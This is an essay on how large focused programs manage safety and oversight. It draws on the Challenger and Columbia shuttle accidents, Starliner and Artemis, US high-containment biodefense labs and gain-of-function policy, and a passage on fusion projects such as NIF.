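The project's structure had little to do with its physical safety. Its laboratories mostly copied pieces of human DNA in bacteria or yeast and read them with machines. A typical mistake put a wrong letter in a database, where someone could correct it later. Trouble at one center did not spread to the others, and a center could stop its machines at any time without endangering anyone. Almost any competent management would probably have avoided disasters.

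The more serious dangers, such as employers rejecting people with a genetic risk of disease, arose outside the laboratories. Careful sequencing could not prevent them, and more accurate sequences might make genetic information easier to misuse. Preventing these harms required laws and medical rules, and ELSI research could contribute to those without controlling the sequencing.

The low physical hazard also made openness easier. The project could publish a human reference sequence every night without creating the kind of danger that publishing a weapon design would. The project is good evidence that a focused program can expose its errors even while racing a competitor. But nobody at a sequencing center had to decide whether to cancel a test that might kill someone, so we can't tell from the project whether openness and paid critics would have been enough to make managers stop.

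## Does safety decay from focus or from losing it? The space shuttle

NASA lost two seven-person crews in the space shuttle, the reusable spaceplane it flew from 1981 to 2011. Challenger broke up shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, and Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003.

Critics of deadlines think the shuttle program was under the same schedule pressure as Apollo. NASA had promised frequent flights in the 1980s, and in 2003 it was hurrying to finish the core of the International Space Station. Defenders of focus reply that the shuttle differed from Apollo because it had no goal as clear as the Moon and its budget was unreliable. They think safety decayed because the program had lost its mission, and that managers pushed to meet launch dates because they had to keep proving the shuttle was worth paying for.

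### Challenger and the O-rings

The shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against burning gas. The design was not supposed to let hot gas damage the rings, but engineers found one partly eroded after the second flight, in 1981. NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, studied the damage, decided that the rings had enough margin, and kept flying. In January 1985, after the coldest launch so far, engineers found that gas had blown past some of the rings. They found some damage to the seals after most flights that year.

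Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. According to *Analysis of NASA's Post-Challenger Response and Relationship to the Columbia Accident* (Gregory, Marcellino and Moyer, 2006), NASA moved the launch from 22 January to the 23rd, then the 26th, then the 27th, when a problem with a hatch handle stopped the countdown. NASA rescheduled for the next morning, although forecasters expected the temperature to fall into the 20s Fahrenheit overnight, which is very cold for Florida.

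That evening, Thiokol's engineers told NASA by teleconference that the cold might keep the rings from sealing. They advised against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the joints on the coldest earlier flight. NASA's booster managers challenged the evidence, which was mixed because gas had also leaked past a ring at 75°F. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to confer privately. One of them told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company then recommended launching. According to Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld's *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, no system safety engineer took part in the call. The next morning, flame from a leaking joint in the right booster burned into the shuttle's external fuel tank, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff.

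The presidential commission on the Challenger accident, chaired by William Rogers, concluded that NASA and Thiokol had accepted growing risk "because they got away with it the last time". The 24 safe flights before the accident were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. NASA lost two of the shuttle's first 113 flights, or about one in 57. If every flight had carried that risk, NASA would still have had about a 65 percent chance of flying the first 24 without a loss.

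The commission also faulted NASA for speeding up its launch schedule without the staff and parts to support it. This is the critics' best evidence from Challenger. But the sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *System Effects*, objects that the commission treated the schedule pressure as NASA's own doing and ignored the White House and congressional budget decisions behind it.

### Did managers break the rules?

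Vaughan studied the decisions that preceded the Challenger disaster for a 1996 book and came to think that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, though many people had concluded that they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. Vaughan found that the managers had gradually changed their minds about what counted as dangerous. She called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a repeated departure from requirements as acceptable because no disaster has followed.

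The warnings were clearer in hindsight. Something went wrong on every shuttle mission, so a damaged part did not stand out. After a flight with O-ring erosion, the next might have little or none, which suggested that engineers had solved the problem. Very unusual incidents seemed unlikely to happen again, and common ones came to seem normal. Senior officials knew about the O-ring problem, but they relied on the booster team's analysis of the risk, which reviewers at each level passed up to the next. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy, because the organization's structure obscured how serious the problem was without anyone hiding it.

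Vaughan's account complicates the case against deadlines by suggesting that they do the most harm when engineers are unsure how bad a problem is. Even under schedule pressure, NASA stopped flying to fix problems that everyone recognized as deadly, such as a cracked fuel duct to a main engine. But it would not stop for a long study of an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

The theory fits the years of flying with damaged rings better than it fits the evening before the launch, when engineers recognized a danger and their managers overruled them. Vaughan attributes this partly to NASA's usual standard of proof, which the engineers' incomplete data could not meet. That may be true, but someone still chose to apply that standard to people arguing for a delay.

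### Columbia and the missing pictures

Insulating foam had been breaking off the external tank and hitting shuttles for 22 years. Engineers tried several fixes, but none worked. Because every shuttle came home, managers began to treat the damage as a maintenance job between flights.

In October 2002 foam from a fitting near the top of the tank hit a booster. At the review before the next flight, managers restated old arguments for why foam was safe, and at the review before Columbia's flight nobody mentioned the incident. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after Columbia's launch, foam from the same area struck its left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found an email in which the head of the mission management team called the earlier reasoning "lousy".

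A team of engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit. Program managers refused because they did not think the pictures were necessary. The engineers then had to show that the wing was dangerously damaged without being able to see it. The board thought the burden should have been on managers to show that the shuttle was safe.

The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater. The foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was meant for, and the Boeing analysts who ran it had recently taken over the work from a more experienced office. Their briefing took 40 minutes, but the mission's managers heard a three-minute version. Engineers at two NASA centers exchanged worried emails, which never reached those managers. Some members of the team later told investigators they had feared ridicule if they pressed their concerns. The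 managers assumed, without studying the question, that nobody could help a damaged shuttle. As Columbia returned, hot gas entered through the hole in the wing and melted the wing's structure from inside.

NASA had promised to launch Node 2, a key part of the space station, by 19 February 2004, and it distributed screensavers that counted down to the date. The schedule had no slack left by December 2002. Columbia was on a science mission that did not go to the station, but a serious foam problem would have delayed the station flights.

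At a hearing published as *The Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003), Harold Gehman, the retired admiral who chaired the board, told the House Committee on Science that every senior manager denied there was schedule pressure, while everyone working directly on the shuttle described it as enormous. NASA was saving time by working weekends and doing some safety checks at the same time instead of one after another. Even so, Gehman said the board did not think schedule pressure had caused the accident.

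People who think safety decays when a program loses focus can cite the shuttle's shrinking budget and unclear purpose. Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld write that the program lost 40 percent of its purchasing power in about a decade, and that NASA sometimes took shuttle money to cover overruns on the space station. Nobody knew how long the shuttle would keep flying, so managers had a reason to put off improvements. In 2000 NASA proposed a set of safety upgrades, then deferred or rejected nearly all of them. Gehman said that without an agreed national vision, NASA lacked clear criteria for making decisions.

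### What the board blamed

The board's formal statement of organizational causes has something for both sides. The table sorts its main items by the explanation they support.

| Cause named by the board | Supports | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Compromises made to win approval for the shuttle | Defenders of focus | NASA accepted a vulnerable design and made promises it could not keep |
| Years of limited resources | Defenders of focus | Cuts delayed upgrades and drove out experienced staff |
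| Changing priorities | Defenders of focus | Managers had no stable goal to plan around |
| No agreed national vision | Defenders of focus | Managers lacked clear criteria for decisions |
| Schedule pressure | Critics of deadlines | Station dates left less time for checks |
| Treating an experimental vehicle as operational | Both | It justified frequent flights and also budget cuts |
| Reliance on past success | Neither | Apollo's managers made the same mistake with pure oxygen |
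| Barriers to communication and dissent | Neither | They can arise with or without a deadline |

More rows support the defenders of focus, but the board did not rank the causes, and several of them are connected. A program that has lost its larger purpose can still face a very demanding deadline. NASA promised the 2004 date after the station's overruns had left the agency "on probation" with its budget overseers. A shortage of money therefore helped create the deadline, which then made it harder to stop and study foam.

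The board was more definite about the remedy than about how much each cause mattered. One office controlled the shuttle's schedule, cost, technical requirements and safety, so it could trade one for another. Gehman called this an excellent system for knowing whom to blame, but not for maximizing safety. The board recommended a separate technical authority, which would help against pressure from a tight deadline or a tight budget. The board did not excuse individuals, though it left discipline to NASA and Congress. Gehman told the committee that accountable people could not hide behind bad management or culture.

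### Forty years of safety offices

NASA had tried to separate safety from its programs several times. In the early 1960s it had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance, which the human spaceflight program funded. The office had disappeared by 1963, leaving contractors and project offices to oversee risk in a loose federation. After the Apollo fire, Congress created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel and made NASA set up separate safety offices at headquarters and its spaceflight centers. The new offices still depended on funding from the programs they checked.

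To end that dependence, the Rogers Commission called in 1986 for a headquarters safety office with direct authority across NASA and no responsibility for running programs. NASA created the office within weeks but did not give its head direct authority, and local programs still funded safety staff at the centers. In 1990 the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". It recommended central funding for safety work, which NASA still had not adopted in 2003.

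NASA also gradually lost some of the improvements it had made after Challenger. A 1995 review led by Christopher Kraft, a former NASA flight director, described the shuttle as mature and recommended reducing its safety organization. It dismissed some objections as part of a "safety shield conspiracy". The next year NASA gave a single contractor responsibility for most shuttle operations, including much of the safety work, and dropped tens of thousands of government inspections. The advisory panel reviewed the contract that year and saw no unacceptable new risk. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found the program was using past success to justify greater risk.

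Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld describe how the shuttle program gradually took over a panel that reviewed its safety. NASA set up the panel in 1981 with members from its safety organizations. The program first asked to send advisers, then got seats on the panel, and by 2000 held the chair and a majority. By then the panel could review only problems outside past experience, so it could not review foam, which was a familiar problem.

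In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, proposed a stronger check. NASA, the operating contractor and an independent safety body would each hold a "key" to a launch, so the safety body could stop any flight. When Columbia flew, the shuttle program manager had a safety staff of one. The board considered the three-key proposal imperfect but agreed that somebody outside the program needed the power to stop a launch.

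An independent reviewer with a veto might not have saved Columbia. None of the outside panels that had examined the shuttle, including the Rogers Commission, had warned about foam. Vaughan explains that the advisory panel visited infrequently and heard mainly about problems that NASA's engineers already considered serious. To catch a hazard like foam, the reviewer would also have needed staff to look through past anomalies and money to run its own tests.

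### After Columbia

NASA set up an engineering and safety center in 2003 and also tried to measure the agency's culture. In early 2004 Behavioral Science Technology, a consulting firm NASA had hired, surveyed employees across the agency and interviewed some of them. The firm found strong support for safety in principle, but many employees did not feel comfortable raising safety concerns with managers. This fits what investigators heard from the Columbia engineers. A survey taken after the accident could not show whether people had learned to keep quiet because of deadlines, budget cuts or NASA's hierarchy.

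The shuttle flew again in July 2005, and a large piece of foam came off the tank on that flight too. It missed the shuttle, but NASA stopped flights for about a year to work on the tank. Before 2003, NASA would probably have treated a strike that did no serious harm as another maintenance job.

### Starliner

The Boeing Starliner, a capsule for taking crews to the space station, raised many of the same questions again. NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX in 2014 so that it could still reach the station if one of them failed. Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the station, several thrusters failed and the capsule temporarily lost full control of its movement. The crew and controllers recovered enough control to dock. NASA later brought Starliner back without its crew, who came home in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

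NASA did not declare the flight a mishap at first, partly out of concern for the program's reputation, and the program investigated itself. In February 2025 NASA appointed a separate investigation team, and a year later NASA published the results. Jared Isaacman, NASA's new Administrator, then classified the flight as a Type A mishap, the most serious category. *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the problems had cost the government about $200 million, a hundred times the threshold for that category.

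The Starliner investigators found evidence of both problems that have been used to explain the shuttle accidents. NASASpaceflight (2026) reports that more than 30 scheduled launch attempts had produced "cumulative schedule pressure and decision fatigue". Witnesses said many people believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner flew. NASA had supervised Boeing so lightly that the agency did not know the spacecraft well enough to certify it with confidence. Isaacman said in a NASA statement that the goal of having two companies able to carry crews had influenced engineering decisions.

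That last finding suggests that a second supplier may not make a program safer. In Apollo, critics thought North American felt secure because NASA had no alternative. With Starliner, NASA had a good alternative, and it saved the mission, but managers were so eager to keep two suppliers that they took more risk with the weaker one. A commitment to continuing a program can apparently bias decisions even without a famous deadline.

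People did object, and NASA eventually made the cautious choice about the crew's return, but the debate was badly run. Roulette describes yelling matches in meetings between Boeing and NASA officials while the astronauts were still on the station. Outsiders have also had trouble judging the technical causes because, as The Space Review notes, those sections of the published report have many redactions. The delay has at least continued for safety reasons. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule* (2026) reports that Starliner will not carry astronauts again until 2028 because it needs further redesign.

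### Artemis

Artemis, NASA's program to return astronauts to the Moon, has a clear goal and a political deadline. Isaacman wants a landing before President Trump leaves office in January 2029 and before China gets there. Artemis II flew a crew around the Moon in April 2026, and NASA plans a landing on Artemis IV in 2028.

The advisory panel had worried since its 2023 report that NASA was attempting too many things for the first time on Artemis III, then planned as the program's first landing. In December 2025 the panel again urged NASA to reconsider. Isaacman, who became Administrator that month, soon turned Artemis III into a test flight in Earth orbit. The panel welcomed the change, but NASA had not acted on its advice for about two years, and Isaacman might have made the same decision without it.

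*NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the panel raised concerns about the Artemis IV landers. They are new designs that need refueling in space, which nobody has yet done with the very cold propellants they use. NASA requires one uncrewed landing and then an engine restart before the mission, but it does not require the lander to show that it can take off and return to lunar orbit. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the panel, said that refueling would need 22 launches. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX is building one of the landers, put the number at six to eight. The panel planned to recommend that NASA reexamine the mission's objectives and perhaps its overall design.

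NASA is also losing staff and money. The panel's report for 2025 linked its main safety concerns to staff losses, unstable budgets, weak technical authority and the way NASA buys services from companies, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). SpaceQ reports that budget cuts will leave NASA with its smallest staff since 1960. If Artemis has an accident, critics of focus will be able to blame the target date and its defenders will be able to blame the cuts, as they did with the shuttle.

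### Evidence that could separate the explanations

NASA's files might help settle the argument. In 2003 the shuttle had 3,233 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy it and kill the crew. Researchers could compare the date of each waiver with the slack in the launch schedule and the program's budget at the time. If deadlines were mainly to blame, managers should have granted more waivers, with less testing, as important dates approached, even when money was plentiful. If the loss of mission and money mattered more, standards should have fallen after budget cuts and changes of plan, whether or not a launch was near. More than a third of the waivers had gone ten years without review, so researchers would have to count neglected waivers as well as new ones.

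The history rules out the simplest versions of both views. Engineers found the first damaged O-ring in 1981, and foam strikes became routine long before anyone set the 2004 deadline for Node 2, so the deadline cannot have started either problem. It may, however, have discouraged people from dealing with foam. A clear mission does not prevent drift either, as the Apollo fire and SUBSAFE's complacency in the 1980s showed.

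In 2004 President George W. Bush gave the shuttle program a definite task, which was to finish the station and then retire, with 2010 as the target. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew. This record could be used to argue that the clearer mission improved safety and that the deadline did no visible harm, but NASA had also changed the tank and begun inspecting each shuttle in orbit. Even if nothing had improved, the shuttle would have had about a 68 percent chance of completing those 22 flights safely at the earlier rate of one loss in 57 flights.

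## Does spreading the work limit harm or leave no one responsible? Biodefense laboratories

A dozen or so US federal agencies own, fund or regulate laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and some do all three. US biodefense has never had an office like the one that controlled the space shuttle's cost, schedule and safety.

Supporters of spreading the work think that many laboratories bring varied judgment, can pursue different vaccines, and can catch one another's mistakes. They also argue that one laboratory can close without stopping the rest. Critics respond that each new laboratory is another place where an accident can start, and that no one is responsible for the work as a whole because each agency oversees its own share.

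Varied judgment can also be dangerous. Suppose ten laboratories consider an experiment that is too risky to be worth doing, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does the experiment is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. A single authority with the same judgment would have only a 10 percent chance of going ahead, but if it did, there might be nobody in a position to object.

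### Growth after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organizations, killing five people and making 17 others ill. The government responded with a large research program on defenses against biological attack. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) put the cost of the new research at $1 billion a year.

The program needed more high-containment laboratories, which operate at the upper two of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for germs such as anthrax that can infect people through the air and may kill them. Level 4 is for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola. For most of the previous 50 years, only the Army and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, had level 4 laboratories. By June 2009, seven were operating in the country, and the total was expected to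 reach 13.

Laboratories must register with the CDC or the Department of Agriculture if they hold "select agents", the germs and toxins on a federal list of severe threats. GAO's figures for the CDC's part of this program show that the laboratories grew faster than the staff who inspected them.

| | 2004 | 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations with registered level 3 laboratories | 150 | 242 |
| Registered level 3 laboratories | 415 | 1,362 |
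| People approved to work with select agents | 8,335 | 10,365 |
| Inspectors | 25 | 28 |
| Program budget | $14.2 million | $12.1 million |

The number of laboratories per inspector rose from about 17 to 49. Some of the increase may reflect how organizations counted, because they could define a laboratory as one room or a whole suite. But the true number of laboratories was higher than the table shows, because level 3 laboratories without select agents did not have to register.

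GAO asked 12 federal agencies whether they were responsible for tracking all high-containment laboratories. All 12 said no, and none knew how many laboratories there were. Each registered laboratory assessed only its own risks, and nobody knew whether the new laboratories were safer than the old ones.

Oversight also relied on laboratories to report their own accidents. In 2006 Texas A&M University failed to tell the CDC that workers had been exposed to select agents. An activist group, the Sunshine Project, uncovered the lapse by obtaining the university's records, and the university paid a $1 million fine, according to The Scientist.

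Britain had a clearer system. Anyone opening a new high-containment laboratory had to notify the national safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, and in many cases get its permission before starting work. But foot-and-mouth virus still escaped from the Pirbright laboratories in southern England in 2007, probably through faulty drains. Because of the notification rule, the government knew how many laboratories it had to oversee, but the rule did not ensure that their drains were maintained.

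GAO asked for a single body to plan and oversee the American laboratories as a whole. The virologist Peter Palese disagreed, telling *The Scientist*, "We are oversighted enough." The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of High-Containment Biological Laboratories* (2009) warned that strict licensing could slow research on vaccines and other defenses. These concerns are legitimate, but they are arguments against more rules for each laboratory, and GAO's main complaint was that nobody was looking at all the laboratories together.

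The government was slow to act on it. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013) found that the country still had not assessed how many laboratories it needed. In 2014 GAO again called the oversight fragmented and self-policing, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*. Three years later GAO was still reminding Congress of its recommendation for a single responsible body.

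### The FBI's suspect worked for the Army

In August 2008 the FBI alleged that Bruce Ivins had carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks alone. Ivins was a microbiologist who had worked for 28 years at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases (USAMRIID) at Fort Detrick, Maryland, and had helped develop an anthrax vaccine for troops. The FBI said he had the expertise and equipment to prepare the spores and was in charge of a flask of highly purified anthrax.

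Ivins had died by suicide a few days before the announcement, so no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores in the letters came from. Other people had access to the flask, and the FBI had spent years investigating another former Army scientist, Steven Hatfill, before clearing him. Ivins may well have been guilty, but the case against him was circumstantial.

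The institute's handling of safety problems is better documented. In December 2001 a coworker told Ivins that she might have been exposed to spores from one of the letters. Ivins tested the shared offices for anthrax and cleaned her desk, but did not tell his superiors, though the rules required it. After a spill the following April, he did more unauthorized testing and this time reported the results. The Army then inspected the building, found that anthrax had escaped from the secure area, and described safety procedures as "lax and inadequately documented".

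The Army was almost the only authority that could have stopped this work. In 2001 federal rules on select agents covered only transfers between laboratories, and Congress extended them to possession and use in 2002. Because so few experts were available, the FBI depended on USAMRIID, a laboratory it later came to suspect. It sent contaminated evidence there for analysis, and Ivins was one of the FBI's technical advisers in the early months.

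In February 2009 the institute's commander froze its work on select agents after finding problems with the inventory, as FAS's *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* reports. This was a responsible decision, though the FBI's accusation had already put the institute under intense scrutiny.

If the FBI was right, the attack came from one of the oldest laboratories in a small and concentrated system, so having few laboratories had not kept the country safe. But the government responded by giving thousands more people access to dangerous germs. GAO found that no agency was responsible for assessing in advance how great a threat such insiders posed.

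### Live anthrax from Dugway

On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live anthrax spores in an Army shipment that should have contained only dead ones. The material came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army test site in Utah that supplied killed anthrax to laboratories working on detectors and other defenses. The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) found that Dugway had prepared 86 batches since 2004 and certified all of them as dead. Dugway still had samples from 33 of them, and 17 of those contained live spores.

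GAO counted 575 shipments of live anthrax between 2004 and 2015 to 194 laboratories and contractors across all 50 states and nine foreign countries. The concentrations were low, and the Army concluded that the public had not been in danger.

The accident does not fully support either side of the argument. The laboratories that received the anthrax were widely scattered, but Dugway was the only Defense Department laboratory that produced and shipped such material on a large scale. Scattering the users did not limit the damage, because they all relied on one supplier's certificate. But one of those users discovered the mistake. A closed program with a single laboratory might have gone on making it for longer, although only one of 194 chances to notice it had led to a warning in more than a decade.

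The Army's investigators could not establish a single cause. Nobody can prove that a batch contains no living spores without testing all of it, which uses it up, and scientists did not fully understand how some spores had survived. The investigators were much more certain about the management, tracing a "culture of complacency" back to at least 2008. They also found that staff had manipulated some of the records used to certify batches as dead. After earlier accidents, Dugway's leaders had blamed outsiders or played down the problem in reports to their superiors.

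Inspectors had missed these problems. They came only every two or three years and usually gave notice, so the laboratory could prepare for them and cut back its work. They checked written procedures and the state of the building but did not review how Dugway produced its material. Army and Navy laboratories working with select agents also answered to four separate chains of command and used different procedures. The investigators recommended putting the Army laboratories under one authority. This would have made responsibility clearer, but inspectors still would not have known that the records were false.

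Both the Defense Department and the CDC could stop the work. In July 2015 the department suspended shipments of killed anthrax. In August the Army's own investigators found contamination in a Dugway laboratory and told the CDC. The CDC suspended the laboratory's registration for anthrax and, three days later, for all select agents. The Army's report named 12 people who might face punishment, including Brigadier General William King, a former commander at Dugway (Burns, 2016, *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*).

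### The halt at Fort Detrick

The CDC used the same power against USAMRIID in 2019. The trouble had begun 14 months earlier, in May 2018, when storms flooded the basement of a plant that heated the laboratories' wastewater to kill any germs in it. The plant dated from 1953, and its tanks leaked. The Army was still using it because a replacement costing more than $30 million had failed in 2016.

The journalist Alison Young describes what happened next in *Did a Military Lab Spill Anthrax Into Public Waterways?* On 25 May an outdoor tank sprayed an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 gallons of untreated wastewater onto grass near an open storm drain. An employee of the National Cancer Institute, which has a building nearby, saw it and called the base. Workers checked the tank only at noon, saw no leak, and took no action. The base's commanders did not learn of the spill until the employee called again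 the following Wednesday, this time with photographs.

Staff at USAMRIID were supposed to disinfect their waste before sending it to the plant, so the water may have contained nothing dangerous. The institute reported that all its tests for germs were negative. But it had taken only five swabs, about a week after the spill and after rain, and it would not release the test reports. The CDC referred questions about the testing to USAMRIID.

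CDC inspectors had visited the plant every year without recognizing how bad its condition was. Samuel Edwin, the head of the CDC's select agent program, had come from USAMRIID, where he had been responsible for making sure its laboratories followed federal rules. Edwin told Young that he had not known of any leaks or corrosion while he worked there. A regulator needs people who understand such laboratories, and few places train them, but an inspector may be slow to suspect problems at a place where he used to be responsible for compliance.

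After the flood, USAMRIID began treating its wastewater with chemicals, which required many changes in how staff worked. Army Times (2019) reports that the CDC suspended the institute's registration on 18 July 2019 until it corrected its deficiencies. The CDC declined to explain further, citing national security. ABC7, a Washington television station, later obtained documents listing the violations, some of which the CDC had labeled "serious".

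The CDC allowed limited work to resume in November 2019 and fully restored the registration on 27 March 2020, according to U.S. Army (2020). A civilian agency had kept the Army's most important biodefense laboratory at least partly closed for eight months, which is strong evidence that a regulator outside the chain of command can stop a military program. Because of the secrecy, the public could not judge whether the CDC had acted too late or too harshly.

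### Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city in the Urals. The government blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB took away hospital records. The anthrax had come from a military laboratory in the city that worked on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union had promised by treaty not to develop.

Ken Alibek, who later became a senior official in the Soviet weapons program, gave a second-hand account of the accident in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). By this account, workers restarted the plant without replacing an exhaust filter that a previous shift had removed. Someone noticed after several hours, and the supervisor stopped work at once, but nobody warned the city. Central control was enough to stop the machinery, but secrecy then kept doctors from learning what their patients had inhaled.

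The false story lasted for 13 years. Soviet doctors presented it to American scientists in 1988, and some, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, found it plausible. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then went to Russia with a team, and two local pathologists who had kept tissue samples and notes hidden from the KGB helped them. The team mapped where the victims had been and showed in *Science* in 1994 that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

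Sverdlovsk is by far the worst of these accidents, but it can't show the effect of central control alone, because the Soviet Union was also hiding a banned weapons program. That gave its officials a reason to lie that American biodefense officials did not have. The cases differ more clearly in what outsiders could do. The company that received Dugway's anthrax could call a regulator, and the Defense Department acknowledged the mistake within days, while people in Sverdlovsk had no one to call.

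### When the funder is also the regulator

An agency that pays for research has chosen it, wants results from it and will share the blame if something goes wrong. If the same agency polices the research, strict enforcement delays its own projects, and it may lose money or support if it publicizes an accident. This can affect the judgment of even honest officials, since they will tend to trust scientists they selected. The same conflict helped persuade Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974.

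NIH funds research, runs its own laboratories, has paid for universities to build new ones, and sets safety rules for work with altered genes. The CDC regulates select agents and also works with them. The CDC's high-containment laboratories lost power in 2007 and 2008, and in July 2014 the agency had to stop shipping dangerous material after its own lapses. GAO concluded in 2017 that the select agent program was not structurally independent of all the laboratories it inspected. By then, inspectors from the Department of Agriculture were taking the lead at the CDC's laboratories, which makes those inspections more independent, although the department also has its own laboratories.

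A funder has some advantages as a regulator because it understands the work and can threaten to withdraw money without going to court. Many companies also follow NIH's rules voluntarily. But NIH has little power over a private laboratory that does not want its money, and cutting off a grant means giving up research that NIH wanted.

### The 2025 stand-down

On 29 April 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, stopped research at another Fort Detrick laboratory, NIH's Integrated Research Facility, in what it called a "safety stand-down". Representative Elfreth's office referred to reports of safety violations, staff misconduct and a possible exposure to Ebola. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, blamed a contractor's personal dispute with a colleague. According to The Blaze, a department official said the contractor had poked holes in the colleague's protective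 equipment, and Bhattacharya said he did not hear about the incident until weeks later. *HHS halts work at high-risk infectious disease lab following repeated safety violations* (Schemmel, 2025) cites a source who said there had been safety incidents for years.

The people in charge of a laboratory can evidently close it even when that sets back their own program, but they are less likely to explain why. In a letter of 18 March 2026, three members of Congress asked when the stand-down had ended, what an FBI investigation had found, and what had happened to the facility's 168 staff (Senator Van Hollen's office, 2026). By then NIH had moved the facility to a different division, and its infectious disease institute was reportedly giving biodefense a lower priority. Without the FBI's findings, outsiders could not tell how much of the disruption was about safety.

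### New rules on dangerous research

Less than a week after the stand-down began, President Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order on gain-of-function research, which gives a germ new properties such as the ability to spread more easily. The order called for suspending federally funded work of this kind that officials considered dangerous, and for a new policy within 120 days with "top-down independent oversight". The timing was hard on universities. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that they had prepared for an earlier policy due to take effect the day after Trump signed the order.

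*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July, more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and are likely to produce any of seven results, such as making a germ more harmful or helping it resist treatment. Scientists must judge whether their own proposals might qualify. A single "independent third-party review body" will examine doubtful cases and may audit up to a quarter of the proposals that scientists have declared harmless. Institutions that fail to report forbidden work can lose their federal life science funding for up to five years.

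This partly fixes the conflict of interest, because a funding agency will no longer review doubtful proposals alone. But the funding agencies will set up the review body, and it can only make recommendations to them. It will be more independent than an agency's own staff but much less independent than a regulator with its own legal powers. Heads of agencies can also ask it for a faster review when research is critical to national security, which is when an agency may be most reluctant to accept a recommendation against the work.

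Many scientists dislike the policy for other reasons. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some who favor stricter regulation fear its vague wording will confuse people. One of them, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thinks it could prove too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes it will discourage research on infectious diseases generally. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology would rather the government invest in safer facilities and training.

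The delay has also held up research. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is usually treatable. The suspensions continue until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the review body exists. CIDRAP expected the policy to take effect in mid-November, but the policy gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to write the guidance.

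Laboratories that take no federal money remain largely outside these rules. The 2025 order called for a plan within 180 days to control their work, but the 2026 policy only encourages them to adopt similar checks and leaves further action to a working group.

NIH is also rewriting its general safety rules. Its *Request for Comment* (2026), published in August and open for responses until 19 October, proposed extending them from altered genes to all biological hazards. According to NIH's summary (2026), institutions would need NIH to approve their safety arrangements every four years and would have to report any incident in a high-containment laboratory. The rules would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, and NIH would still be overseeing research that it pays for. They also would not establish how many high-containment laboratories the country needs, which GAO asked the government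 to work out in 2009.

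## Does outside review change what a program does? Fusion

Many of the people who oversee US biodefense are employed by agencies that also fund it, so it is hard to tell how much a more independent reviewer would change. Fusion research offers a better test. Since the 1990s, advisers, auditors, funders and a nuclear regulator have examined two focused programs, the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California and ITER in southern France. Both aim to release energy by fusing light atoms, usually forms of hydrogen, and both have run years late and far over budget.

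People who favor outside review think the managers of a program with a single goal cannot judge their own program, because their careers depend on reaching that goal. Skeptics reply that managers can choose friendly reviewers, limit what those reviewers see, and delay acting on their advice until the program has spent so much that nobody wants to stop it.

### The overrun at Livermore

NIF aims 192 laser beams at a tiny fuel capsule. Its goal is ignition, which means getting more energy out of the fuel than the lasers deliver. The US Department of Energy wanted NIF mainly so scientists could study nuclear weapons without test explosions. The University of California ran the laboratory that built it, Lawrence Livermore, under a contract with the department. The original plan was to finish in 2002 for $1.1 billion, plus about $1 billion for supporting research.

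In June 1999 Energy Secretary Bill Richardson visited the site and announced that NIF was "on time and on budget". Less than three months later the department admitted that the project was two years late and could cost $350 million more than planned, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Energy Dept. Admits Laser Program Has Major Flaws* (1999).

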